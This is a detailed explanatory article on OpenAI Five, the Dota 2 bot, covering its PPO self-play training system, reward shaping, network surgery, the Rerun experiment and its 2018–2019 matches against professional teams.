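# OpenAI Five: the Dota 2 project, its 2019 paper and its influence on OpenAI's bets on scale

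## From a one-on-one bot to a team of five: the game and the training system, 2017 to 2018

OpenAI Five was a program that played all five members of a team in the video game Dota 2. OpenAI, the San Francisco AI laboratory founded in 2015, trained it by having it play against itself on thousands of machines. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, and OpenAI announced that it was the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game. Greg Brockman, who helped start the project and is now OpenAI's president, says the company learned from it to bet on scale, a subject he discussed with John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint. The fullest account of how the system worked is *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Berner, Brockman and colleagues, which OpenAI published in December 2019.

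### The game, and why it is hard for a machine

Valve released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five start in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the large building in the enemy base, called the ancient. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own spells and strengths. Three lanes connect the bases. Towers guard the lanes, and waves of weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down them, fighting any enemies they meet. A hero who lands the killing blow on an enemy creep earns gold, which buys items. Heroes also gain experience, which unlocks and improves their spells. Teams therefore spend much of a match competing for gold and experience that help them only later, in fights between whole teams and attacks on buildings.

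A game lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, which comes to about 20,000 decisions a game. A choice in the fifth minute may matter in the fortieth, and training somehow has to work out which of the thousands of choices in between deserve the credit. The program also played half blind, because a team can see only the ground near its own heroes and buildings. Players call the rest the fog of war. Berner and colleagues compared the game with chess and Go along these lines:

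| | Chess | Go | Dota 2, as OpenAI Five played it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves or decisions in a game | 80 | 150 | about 20,000 |
| Values in one observation | about 1,000 | about 6,000 | about 16,000 |
| Actions to choose from at each step | 35 | 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| What the player cannot see | nothing | nothing | everything in the fog of war |

The number of actions is so high because each action combines several choices. The program picked a command (move, attack, cast this spell, use that item) and then, if the command required them, one of 189 units to target, one of 81 points on a small grid, and a delay of zero to three frames. With the maximum of 30 commands, this gives 30 × 189 × 81 × 4 = 1,837,080 combinations, most of them meaningless at any given moment. Berner and colleagues counted only the available combinations in the two games against OG and found averages from 8,000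 to 80,000, depending on the hero.

The program received its observations as lists of numbers from Valve's programming interface for bots, because drawing the screen for every training game would have taken many times more computing power. This gave it some advantage, since it got all the visible information at every step, while a human has to click around the map and through menus. Berner and colleagues did not think this biased the comparison with humans significantly. Reaction speed was the more obvious complaint. In July 2018 OpenAI slowed the system's reactions from 80 to 200 milliseconds, much closer to a human's, and saw no change in how it played.

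### Reinforcement learning, self-play and PPO

In reinforcement learning, a program, or agent, learns by trial and error instead of being shown the correct moves. It observes the game, acts, and receives a number, the reward, which is high when things go well. Training adjusts the agent's policy, a neural network that turns what the agent has observed into a probability for each possible action, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent draws its action from those probabilities. The core of OpenAI Five's policy was an LSTM, a network layer with a memory that carries information from one time step to the next. Memory matters in Dota 2 because an enemy can walk into the fog and come back out somewhere else.

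In self-play, the agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve at the same pace as it does, and it needs no human games to copy. This was a large part of the method's appeal for OpenAI, because a system that learns from a fixed set of examples can be only as good as those examples, while self-play data improve with the agent.

The delicate part is deciding how far to change the policy after each round of games. Too large a change can wreck skills that took weeks to learn. OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues had introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO adjusts the policy to raise the average, over all the actions in the data, of

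min( ratio × Â, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â ).

The ratio is the new policy's probability for an action divided by the old policy's. Â, the advantage, estimates how much better the action turned out than the agent's forecast. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2. If the old policy gave an attack a probability of 0.10 and the attack went better than forecast, raising that probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.12. If the attack went worse than forecast, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.08. The policy can still drift outside these limits, but the objective doesn't reward it for moving further in that direction.

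None of this was specific to Dota. PPO was already the default algorithm at OpenAI in 2017, and people who train language models still use it as a reference point, as in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026). The Dota team had also considered other methods, including Q-learning and evolutionary strategies, but PPO was the first to show any progress.

### The one-on-one bot of 2017

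OpenAI chose the game by going down the list of most popular games on the streaming site Twitch, Brockman said in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a podcast interview. League of Legends came first, but the team chose Dota 2 because it ran on Linux and had a programming interface, which League of Legends did not. One engineer, Rafal Józefowicz, then spent about three months writing a bot by hand, rule by rule. He had played only three or four games of Dota but had watched more than 1,000 hours of it. His colleague Szymon Sidor returned from vacation to find that a reinforcement learning bot, which took a week or two of engineering, was beating the handwritten one.

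That bot started on a much smaller problem, learning to "kite" an opponent on a circular island, which means hitting it while staying out of its reach. It succeeded against a scripted enemy but then failed against people. The researcher Jonathan Raiman told Synced for *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018) that people moved in ways that had not come up in training. The team began to randomize the training games, making heroes faster, slower or briefly unable to walk, and the bot started to beat humans. Randomization also worked for one-on-one Dota, a short form of the game in which the first player to score two kills or destroy a tower wins.

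The bot then improved quickly. In early June 2017 it beat a tester with a matchmaking rating of 1,500, near the bottom of the player base. On 8 July it narrowly won its first game against a semi-professional rated 7,500, a level that 99.99% of players never reach. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives a day-by-day account of what followed at The International, the game's annual championship in Seattle, and the Y Combinator interview adds some less flattering details.

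On Monday 7 August the bot beat Blitz, a former professional, 3–0. It then won two games against a stronger player, Pajkatt, and lost the third, in which Pajkatt bought a magic wand early. A wand gains charges when an enemy casts spells in view of its owner, who can later spend them to heal during a fight. The bot's purchases followed one of a few dozen preset plans, none of which included an early wand, so it had never faced one in its games against itself. It was normally very good at calculating who would win a fight, but here it didn't account for the healing Pajkatt had in reserve.

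To fix this, the team added the wand to the list, so that the bot would sometimes buy one and sometimes face an opponent who had one. Training from scratch took about two weeks and they had only days, so they edited the running experiment overnight. Two people reviewed every change until six in the morning, because nobody trusted one tired person to do it alone. The bot was training again by 11 a.m. on Tuesday.

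At 1 p.m. on Wednesday, three hours before the bot was to play Arteezy, one of the best players in the world, the semi-professional tester declared the new version broken because it was taking damage in the first wave of creeps for no apparent reason. He ran in to show how easily he could kill it, but lost five times before he found a way to beat it. The bot had learned to bait opponents by making itself look weak, drawing them into an attack, and then fighting back at full strength. The reward did not specify this tactic. It had worked against the copies that the bot trained with, but it was a poor strategy against a patient opponent because the bot really did lose health.

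The team now had Monday's bot, which played the first wave properly, and a new version that was far better afterwards, so they had Monday's bot play the opening and then hand over to the new one. The code was ready twenty minutes before the match, and Sidor stood beside Arteezy, ready to distract him in case the bot did something silly during the switch. They also kept training the new version, because they thought the counter to baiting was just to play soundly and that self-play would find it. Three more hours of training were enough. The joined bot beat Arteezy three times, then the retrained one beat him as well, and the day ended 10–0. On Thursday the bot beat Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0. On Friday it beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage. According to Upcomer's *Elon Musk's OpenAI bot beats top Dota 2 players*, Brockman told the audience there that an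 hour of training was enough to crush the game's built-in bots.

This proved less than the scores suggest. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, guessed the next day that the bot could probably play only one matchup, with both sides using the hero Shadow Fiend. When OpenAI let visitors at the championship play more than 1,000 games against the bot, they found several reliable ways to win. In one, which the bot had not encountered before, players lured its creeps into chasing them around the map, wave after wave, until its tower fell.

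OpenAI wrote in *Dota 2* (2017), its announcement of the win over Dendi, that the bot used no imitation learning. Yet Brockman told Y Combinator that he had trained a model on recordings of expert games until it could "creep block" (walk in front of its own creeps to slow them down), and that a colleague then refined this skill with reinforcement learning. These statements are hard to reconcile, at least for the first seconds of a game. The discrepancy probably matters little for the larger result, because a later two-on-two model learned creep blocking without guidance.

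### The training system for five heroes

By June 2018 OpenAI had a five-player version that was beating amateur teams under restricted rules (OpenAI, 2018). It trained on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores and played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota a day. OpenAI said it was somewhat surprised by the results. Like most researchers in the field, the team had expected that planning over such long games would need new kinds of algorithm, such as ones that break a task into a hierarchy of sub-tasks. Instead they kept PPO and trained it at a much larger scale. They also made the agent look further ahead. Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to rewards further in the future, and in the PPO paper the longest half-life of that weight was half a second of play. OpenAI Five's rose from 46 seconds to five minutes during training.

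The first five-player system did not take much more computation to train than the one-on-one bot, but the amount rose steeply afterwards. In its report on a test match that August, OpenAI (2018) put the one-on-one bot at 8 PFLOP/s-days, the June version of the five-player system at 11 and the August version at 35. (One PFLOP/s-day is the computation done in a day at 10^15 operations a second.)

The system had four types of machine, and the easiest way to understand them is to follow one stretch of play around the loop.

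1. A rollout machine, which has only CPUs, runs a game to produce training data. It runs at about half normal speed, because the team found that they could then fit slightly more than twice as many games on the same hardware.
2. At every time step the rollout machine sends its observations to a forward-pass GPU. This machine holds a copy of the policy, handles about 60 requests together, and sends back an action for each hero.
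3. After 256 time steps, or 34 seconds of play, the rollout machine ships the record to an optimizer, a GPU machine that computes updates to the policy. The game carries on meanwhile. Each optimizer keeps a buffer of recent data, draws samples from it at random, and calculates how to change the network. All the optimizers average their results and apply the same update.
4. After every 32 updates the optimizers publish a new version of the policy to the controller, a central store. The forward-pass GPUs check the controller frequently and load the newest version, often in the middle of a game.

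At its largest, the system had 1,536 optimizers. Each worked on 120 samples at once, and each sample covered 16 consecutive time steps, so the batch size for one update was 1,536 × 120 × 16 = 2,949,120 time steps. For part of the run, the optimizers took 128 samples each, which raised the batch size to 3,145,728. A time step covered four frames, or 0.133 seconds, so an update with 120 samples per optimizer used about 109 hours of Dota, with five heroes' decisions at each step. Only about 30% of the money went on the optimizers. Another 30% paid for the forward-pass GPUs, 30% for the CPUs that ran the games, and the rest for overheads.

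Five copies of the same network controlled the five heroes, each with its own memory. Teammates in Dota share their vision, so the copies received almost the same observations, plus an input identifying the hero each one controlled. The heroes had no channel for sending each other messages, although the final design pooled part of the processed observations across the copies. The network's LSTM had 1,024 units in June 2018 and reached 4,096 after a doubling in mid-training that August. By then it made up 84% of the network's roughly 159 million parameters.

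For opponents, the agent met its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. Without the older ones it might learn a narrow set of tricks that beat its immediate predecessor and forget how to handle everything else, a failure that OpenAI called strategy collapse. The system did not pick old versions evenly. Each past version i had a quality score q_i, and its chance p_i of selection was proportional to e^(q_i). When the current agent beat it, the score fell:

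q_i ← q_i − 0.01 / (N p_i),

where N is the number of past versions. When the old version won, its score stayed put. Versions that the agent could beat easily thus faded from the schedule, and those that still gave it trouble stayed on. Dividing by p_i corrects for the fact that a frequent opponent has more chances to lose.

The team kept the randomization from 2017 and added to it. One addition involved Roshan, a powerful neutral monster that drops valuable items. Early in training, Roshan killed any hero who came near, and the agent learned to stay away for good. The team therefore set his health at random in training games, sometimes close to zero, and the agent learned that killing him was worthwhile. The team also penalized heroes who strayed from randomly assigned lanes, to stop all five from clumping together, but a later test showed little benefit.

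### Reward and team spirit

Only winning counts in Dota, but a reward that arrives once in 20,000 decisions gives a system very little to learn from. OpenAI therefore used a shaped reward, which added smaller rewards for things that human players generally consider good. Team members who knew the game drew up the list at the start of the project and hardly changed it afterward. A win gave 5 to every hero on the team, destroying an outermost tower gave 2.25, and each unit of gold gave 0.006 to the hero who earned it. Dying subtracted 1. Killing an enemy hero subtracted 0.6, because the gold and experience from a kill already brought such a large reward that the team wanted to reduce the total.

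The system then subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own, so that both teams could not gain at once. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so strong that late rewards would otherwise outweigh early ones. Destroying a barracks, one of the buildings inside the enemy base, had a nominal reward of 6, more than the reward for winning, but thirty minutes into a game this fell to 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3.

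Reward shaping helped a great deal but was not essential. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues based the agent's reward only on whether it won or lost. The agent learned far more slowly but still reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and the team's handwritten bot scores about 105.

With five heroes there is a further question of who gets the reward. If a hero collects only what it earns itself, it has little reason to help a teammate. If the team splits everything equally, each hero's reward depends mostly on what four others did, and it becomes hard to tell a good action from a lucky one. OpenAI's answer was a setting called team spirit, τ, between 0 and 1. If hero i earns ρ_i and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

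r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄.

If one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, the average is 2. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and each of the others receives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The total is still 10. At τ = 0, the first hero would keep all 10, and at τ = 1, each hero would get 2.

OpenAI Five's level of reward sharing between heroes began at 0.3 and ended at 1, which is full sharing. In short test runs, purely selfish heroes learned fastest at the start and a value of 0.5 did best somewhat later, which fits the idea that heroes should learn to fight before they learn to share. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to work best in the long run because it matches the real goal, but those tests covered only early training.

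### What the programmers kept for themselves

Until the end of the project, handwritten rules determined the order in which each hero improved its spells, which items it bought, and which of those it kept ready for use or stored in its backpack. They also controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. A separate program chose the heroes before each match by looking up the network's predicted chance of winning for every possible pair of line-ups, about 11 million in August 2018.

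Human games entered the system in only one place, the rules for buying items. During training the team varied the shopping plans at random so that the agent would meet opponents with unfamiliar equipment, which it had not done before it faced Pajkatt's wand. They chose the substitute items from those people usually buy for each hero. Most of the scripts remained because the project had begun with the policy in charge of a few actions and had handed over more as it went along. Each handover took engineering work and carried some risk, because an agent that uses a new action badly at first may learn never to use it. Berner and colleagues thought the agent could have played better without the remaining scripts, but it was already beating the best humans with them, and they left them in.

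## Keeping one training run alive for ten months: surgery and the Rerun test

The team had to alter the network in the middle of training each time they handed an action from a script to the policy. They also altered it to try new observations, rewards and layer sizes, and to add heroes and items a few at a time. Valve kept revising Dota too, and an agent that was going to face professionals had to play the current version. On average, something substantial changed about every two weeks.

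If a trained network takes 16,000 numbers in a certain order and a changed version of the game sends 16,003, the network's weights no longer line up with its inputs. The safe response is to start again from random weights, and OpenAI wrote in August 2018 that this was its usual practice for every major revision. This became impractical as the agent improved, because a strong agent took months to train. After that month's championship, there was also little hardware left for training a replacement alongside the old agent. OpenAI explained the following April that most of the project's computing power was already going into one model, and that it could add more only by training that model for longer.

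The schedule was tightest just before the match with the world champions, OG. Valve had released version 7.21d by 26 March 2019, when *Valve releases patch 7.21d following conclusion of Stockholm major* (gabhernandez, 2019) described its changes to the heroes. OpenAI moved its agent to the new version on 5 April, eight days before the match. The team later needed two months to train an agent from scratch.

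OpenAI used surgery, a set of tools for editing a trained network so that it fits a new setup and plays as well as before. With these tools, the team kept a single run going from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019.

### Making the new network play like the old one

The simplest case is a network that gets bigger while the game, the observations and the actions stay the same. Here the team could demand that the new policy π̂ give every action exactly the same probability as the old policy π did, for every possible observation o:

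π̂(o) = π(o).

The idea came from *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015), which aimed to save researchers at Google from retraining image classifiers every time they tried a larger design. The method widens a layer by copying some of its units. If a unit's outgoing weight is 6, the unit and its copy each get a weight of 3, so the next layer receives the same total as before. Adding a little noise then lets the two units learn different things.

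OpenAI gave its new units random incoming weights instead, and outgoing weights of zero. Suppose that one layer computes y = W₁x + B₁ from its input x, and the next computes z = W₂y + B₂. The wider version uses

Ŵ₁ = [W₁ ; R],  B̂₁ = [B₁ ; R],  Ŵ₂ = [W₂  0],

where R stands for extra rows of random numbers and 0 for extra columns of zeros. The old units produce what they always did. The new ones produce noise, but the next layer multiplies it by zero, so z does not change. The random numbers are there because units that start out identical also receive identical updates, and would remain duplicates forever.

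New observations need a slightly different rule, since a policy with more inputs can't be the same function of its inputs. The situation in the game is still the same, though. If E is the program that turns a game state s into a list of numbers, and Ê is the version that produces a longer list, the team could require

π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s))

for every s. They met this by giving each new input a weight of zero.

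A unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 1 computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Suppose it gains a third input, such as the number of seconds until a power-up appears, with a value of 7. If the new weight is 0, the unit still computes 5. The weight can still learn, because training adjusts a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, here 7. If a slightly higher output would earn more reward, the weight might rise to 0.01 and the output to 5.07. If the team had started the weight at a random value such as 0.5, the output would have jumped to 8.5. Many such jumps together would have made the agent play badly, and the large corrections that followed would have destroyed what it had learned.

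The same tools could split one part of the network into two. A single output originally chose both where a hero walked and where it placed wards, small items that let a team see part of the map. The agent often placed wards in the direction it seemed to be heading. OpenAI said the team cloned the output, so both copies started with the same weights and training could then change each one separately.

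Working out which weights to keep took manual work and a good knowledge of the network. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated this step by tracing which observations affect which weights. When they added 12 observations per hero to the network that had played OG, they carried over 98.68% of the parameters. The faster of their two methods took 38 seconds on an ordinary Intel processor.

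### When an exact copy was impossible

On 26 August 2018 the team doubled the LSTM from 2,048 units to 4,096. The number of connections among units grows with the square of the number of units, so the whole network grew from about 44 million parameters to 157 million. An LSTM feeds its output back into itself at the next time step, so the team could not isolate the new units as they could in an ordinary layer. Random weights of normal size would have disturbed the old units, and weights of zero would have kept the new units identical to one another. The team instead used small random weights, trying several sizes and keeping the largest that did not noticeably lower the agent's TrueSkill rating.

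New actions caused a different problem. In Dota a player can pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, which is called buyback, and until December 2018 a script decided when to do it. When the team first gave the decision to the policy in all training games at once, the policy handled it worse than the script had. Because both sides in every game were now misusing buyback, the agent began to adapt its entire strategy to such games, and its overall skill fell a long way. It would probably have recovered, but only after using a lot of computation to relearn things it already knew. The team therefore phased the action in, slowly raising the share of training games in which the policy controlled buyback from 0% to 100%. If TrueSkill fell on the way, they went back and tried again more slowly. New versions of Dota were easier to introduce because the old policy usually played them well enough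 to adapt without help.

After each surgery, the team ran training for several hours with a learning rate of zero, so the system played games and calculated updates without applying them. The team did this because Adam, the standard method OpenAI Five used to update the weights, sets its step sizes from running averages of recent updates, and those averages needed time to adjust to the new network. The team also had to perform surgery on every stored older version of the agent, because those versions still served as opponents, and any version damaged in the process would have remained a weak opponent permanently.

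Surgery could rarely remove parts of the network, because deleting weights usually changes its output. The team instead left obsolete observations in place and fed them constant values. One of these leftovers was the team spirit setting, which the team had once drawn at random for each game from four options. They told the agent which option applied using 128 learned numbers per option. They soon fixed the input to one option, and from then on an ordinary constant in the next layer could have done the same job as its 128 numbers. Later, a team member debugging a failed surgery replaced those numbers with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one. An arbitrary change to a trained network should nearly always make it worse, and random changes to these numbers did. Only moving them toward zero helped. Training may have missed the improvement because the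 shaped reward stayed about the same while the win rate rose, but Berner and colleagues could not explain why zero was special.

### Rerun

To find out what the project had saved and lost by using surgery, the team trained a second agent, called Rerun, from random weights, using the final network and game version. Berner and colleagues say that training started on 18 May 2019, but they give its end date as 12 June in one place and 12 July in another. Only the July date can be right, since they also say that training took two months and that they lowered the learning rate on day 42.

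| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 months, including 180 days of training | 2 months |
| Computation by the optimizers, in PFLOP/s-days | 770 ± 50 by the OG match | 150 ± 5 |
| Number of optimizers | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
| Batch size, in time steps | 983,040 to 3,145,728 | 983,040 |
| Team spirit at the end | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Lowest learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |

Rerun used about a fifth of the computation that OpenAI Five did, and it won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five's final version. The team stopped it while it was still improving because they had only wanted to check that the final code could reproduce the old agent's skill. They had not yet reached the last steps of their planned schedule, which would have changed settings such as team spirit to match OpenAI Five's.

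Rerun had one problem that the original run had avoided. Divine Rapier is an item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, so an enemy can pick it up. When Rerun's agents began to use it, their reward and TrueSkill fell, but TrueSkill kept rising when the team banned the item and tried again. The original agent had met the item only in November 2018, after its team spirit had reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that when heroes share less of their reward, a valuable item that can change hands makes each hero's reward too erratic to predict. The order in which an agent meets new things can evidently matter, and the original agent happened to meet them in an order that helped.

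Berner and colleagues used Rerun to estimate how long the project would have taken without surgery. Twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10. They called this a naive comparison and said they would probably have made fewer changes without surgery. Raiman and colleagues repeated the figure without that caveat.

Surgery clearly saved a lot of time, but "four times faster" is a guess. The number of surgeries is uncertain, since Berner and colleagues wrote of more than twenty, but their dated list has only 15 entries after the start of the run, some of which combine several changes. Not every restart would have needed two months, either. An agent restarted in the autumn of 2018 only had to get back to the skill of that autumn, and Rerun reached a TrueSkill of 210 in 13 days and 245 in 33. (Rerun used settings that the team did not yet know in 2018, so real restarts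 would have been slower.) The team could also have saved up its changes and made five restarts of two months each in the same ten months. On the other hand, the 10 months include time lost to crashes and to failed changes that the team undid, while the 40 months include no time for such problems. Counting only days of training, restarts would have taken about 1,200 days, against 180 with surgery.

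Surgery has little use when the game and the design are fixed from the beginning, as Berner and colleagues said. They could not have started with Rerun, though, because its network and settings came out of the ten months of experiments. Surgery also let them always experiment on a strong agent. Some items matter only in expert play, so an agent just starting from random weights could not have shown whether adding them helped. A similar project could sensibly use surgery during development and then train the final agent from scratch, which in this case would have added about 20% to the computation. If a new version of the game came out shortly before a match, that agent would still need surgery.

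### What the compute totals leave out

The 770 PFLOP/s-days cover only the optimizers. Berner and colleagues divided the run at each major surgery or change of batch size. For each stretch, they multiplied the number of updates by the number of optimizers and by the operations each one performed per update, then added up the results. They put the uncertainty at 5 to 10%. The total had reached 820 PFLOP/s-days by the time they switched the agent off, nine days after the OG match.

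The total covers only the optimizers, which accounted for about 30% of the run's cost. It also excludes side experiments and false starts, so the project as a whole used far more. Researchers usually leave out side experiments when they report the size of a training run, so the figure is comparable with others from the time.

Surgery makes the total compute harder to interpret because it blurs the line between the final run and the work that led up to it. If a team trains an agent for five months, changes the game and starts again, the usual method of counting leaves out those five months. If the team operates on the old agent instead, the five months count, even though they used the same compute either way. Even the starting date is uncertain. In August 2018 OpenAI wrote that the agent's parameters had been in training since 9 June, through six revisions, yet the later paper counts from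 30 June. The difference can't be large, since OpenAI's estimate for the entire August version was 35 PFLOP/s-days. Rerun has none of these problems, so its 150 PFLOP/s-days is the better measure of the compute needed to train an agent of this quality once the team knew how.

### Why the older agent stalled

OpenAI Five eventually stopped improving at a level that Rerun went on to pass. Berner and colleagues reported this without giving a cause.

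One candidate is loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn new things. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues, lists performance plateaus among the effects. OpenAI Five seems a likely case because it was trained with PPO for ten months on a task that kept changing. According to research cited in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained with PPO eventually collapse, and do so sooner when the task changes. But the underlying cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, as *AltNet* (2025) notes, and a plateau can have other explanations. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023), researchers restored agents' ability to learn in mid-training and compared them with untouched copies. In the video game Assault, an agent that had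 stopped improving did no better after the treatment.

The damage might also come simply from starting with old weights. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) reports that image classifiers trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it did worse on new images than classifiers trained on everything from the start. Chen and colleagues had found that their widened networks became as accurate as fresh ones, but they had widened a network only once and kept the same data, a much smaller change than OpenAI Five went through.

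Another possibility is that the team had tuned the old agent badly. They lacked the resources to test each setting separately, so they experimented on the one run they had. In the last days before the August 2018 championship, they suspected the agent was not yet as good as the best humans and tried one learning rate after another in the hope of a sudden gain. The agent lost both of its games there. The team later called this sort of frantic tuning "designing skyscrapers", apparently after the shape of the learning-rate graph. Rerun had a simple schedule in which only four settings changed. A single run of each kind is not enough to separate the effects of surgery, age, tuning and luck.

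### Growing and reusing networks since 2019

OpenAI soon had a more flexible method. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), its robotics team trained a new network, the student, to match the action probabilities and reward forecasts of the old network, the teacher, while the student controlled the hand. The student could have any internal design, as long as the available actions stayed the same. Surgery could not convert a network to an arbitrary new design, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues pointed out in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which described OpenAI Five's approach as ad hoc. They argued that researchers should routinely build on earlier agents, partly because few groups can afford to train large ones from scratch.

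Developers of language models now face similar problems. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek gave an existing model a new component that selects which parts of a long text the model attends to. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the developers first trained this component with everything else frozen, then trained all the weights together at a much lower learning rate. As with buyback, they introduced the new part gently so that it would not disrupt the rest of the model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long reinforcement learning runs on a language model in which scores stalled or suddenly dropped. The researchers restored progress by clearing the optimizer's running averages and replacing the older copy of the model that they used to keep the new one from diverging too far.

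Recent experiments also cast doubt on OpenAI's rule that a new network must start out playing exactly like the old one. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) enlarged language models by multiplying the old weights by 0.4, setting the new weights to zero and adding noise to all of them. The enlarged model was worse at first, but soon recovered and ended up better than one enlarged by the Net2Net method. The rule may still make sense for an agent like OpenAI Five, which learns from its own games, because when it plays worse it also has worse games to learn from. A language model's training text stays the same even if the model gets worse for a while. The experiments also showed that doubling the number of parameters gave the most reliable gains, and that beyond a certain growth factor it was better to train a new model from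 scratch. OpenAI's LSTM operation had multiplied the parameters by 3.6. Mallik and colleagues also noted that companies rarely grow models this way in production.

How long the old model has trained matters too. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments in which they trained a model on D₁ words or word fragments and then either enlarged it or moved it to a new subject for another D₂. Its final error L followed the formula

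L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E,

where the other letters stand for positive constants. A longer first stage gives the model a better starting point, but it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each further round of training achieves less. Liew and Kato use the formula to estimate when a developer should give up on the old model and start again.

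## The matches of 2018 and 2019, and what the experiments showed about compute and data

OpenAI Five first played a strong human team on 5 August 2018, about five weeks into the ten-month run. These are its major matches from then on, as Berner and colleagues listed them:

| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Length of games, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Blitz and four other expert players | 2–1 | won in 22 and 25, lost in 36 |
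| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 | won in 17, lost in 49 and 39 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | lost in 52 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | 0–1 | lost in 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 | won in 49, 48 and 32 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 | won in 24, 25, 28 and 26 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 | won in 17, 32 and 28 |
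| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | won in 38 and 21 |

### August 2018: quick wins and long losses

The opponents on 5 August ranked in the top 0.05% of players, and four of the five had played professionally. OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning the first game at 95%, although spectators thought the line-ups were about even. It won that game easily and also won the second. For the third, the audience deliberately chose a bad team of heroes for it. OpenAI reported the next day that the system's estimated chance of winning began at 2.9% and rose to 17% at one point, but that it lost the game.

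In those games each hero had its own invulnerable courier, whereas in normal Dota the five heroes on a team share one that enemies can kill. The couriers kept delivering healing items, so the agent's heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to go home to recover. Many observers felt that this wasn't real Dota, and OpenAI switched to a single courier for The International, where outsiders also chose the line-ups. The agent had only six days to train with the new rule. It lost to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, and then to a group of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributed the losses to too little training, bugs and the remaining scripts, not to the courier. It offered no test of this, and six days is a short time to change a style of play that depended on constant healing.

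In August 2018 OpenAI Five's wins all took 25 minutes or less, and its losses all took more than 35. Berner and colleagues wrote that the early agent prioritized big team fights over collecting gold for later. If it got ahead it won quickly, but if it fell behind it had no way to recover. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players*, both teams at The International seemed to notice that gold mattered more than the number of kills. The teams also amused themselves by trapping the program's heroes in places it could not get them out of.

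On 18 August, the team removed what its list of surgeries calls "cheating" observations, which the paper never explains. If these observations gave the agent information that a human could not have, the games of 5 and 9 August are weaker evidence than they seem, though the later matches are unaffected.

### Ten private wins, then OG

Between October and February the program played ten private games against three professional teams and won them all. Two of the games against Team Lithium lasted more than 48 minutes, so it could now win long games too. It had learned to direct gold to its strongest heroes and to avoid fights when it was behind, as human teams do.

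OG came closest to winning in the first game on 13 April. After about five minutes they killed three of the program's heroes in quick succession, and its estimated chance of winning fell. At 18 minutes they led by 19 kills to 16, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros*. At about that point the program killed three OG heroes in a row, gathered its team in the middle lane and estimated its chance of winning at 95%. Most of the developers still thought the game looked even, one of them recalled in a Reddit question-and-answer thread started by their colleague nadipity. OG's captain, Johan Sundstein, who plays as N0tail, said afterwards that he had thought the first game was theirs "for sure". The second game took only 21 minutes.

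OpenAI attributed the turnaround since August to eight times as much training compute, but the team had also enlarged the network and added observations and actions. The new version beat the August one in 99.9% of games, although the two played on a release of Dota that only the new version had trained on.

Irpan (2019) noted that one ranking put OG only 11th in the world by the time of the match, but he didn't think this changed much. The program had beaten other professional teams, and in his view going from semi-professional to professional skill mostly took more training. The small number of games is a bigger reservation about the result. N0tail thought that OG would take at least one game out of five and would win "very very reliably" if they could play 50. The program's weights did not change between games, so a team that found a weakness could use it again.

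### The Arena

OpenAI let the public look for such weaknesses from 18 to 21 April. In the OpenAI Five Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against the program, which won 7,215, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of those games, often right after a bad hero draft, and OpenAI counted each as a win for the program. Without them, the program won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. Most of the people who left were presumably losing, so the higher figure is defensible.

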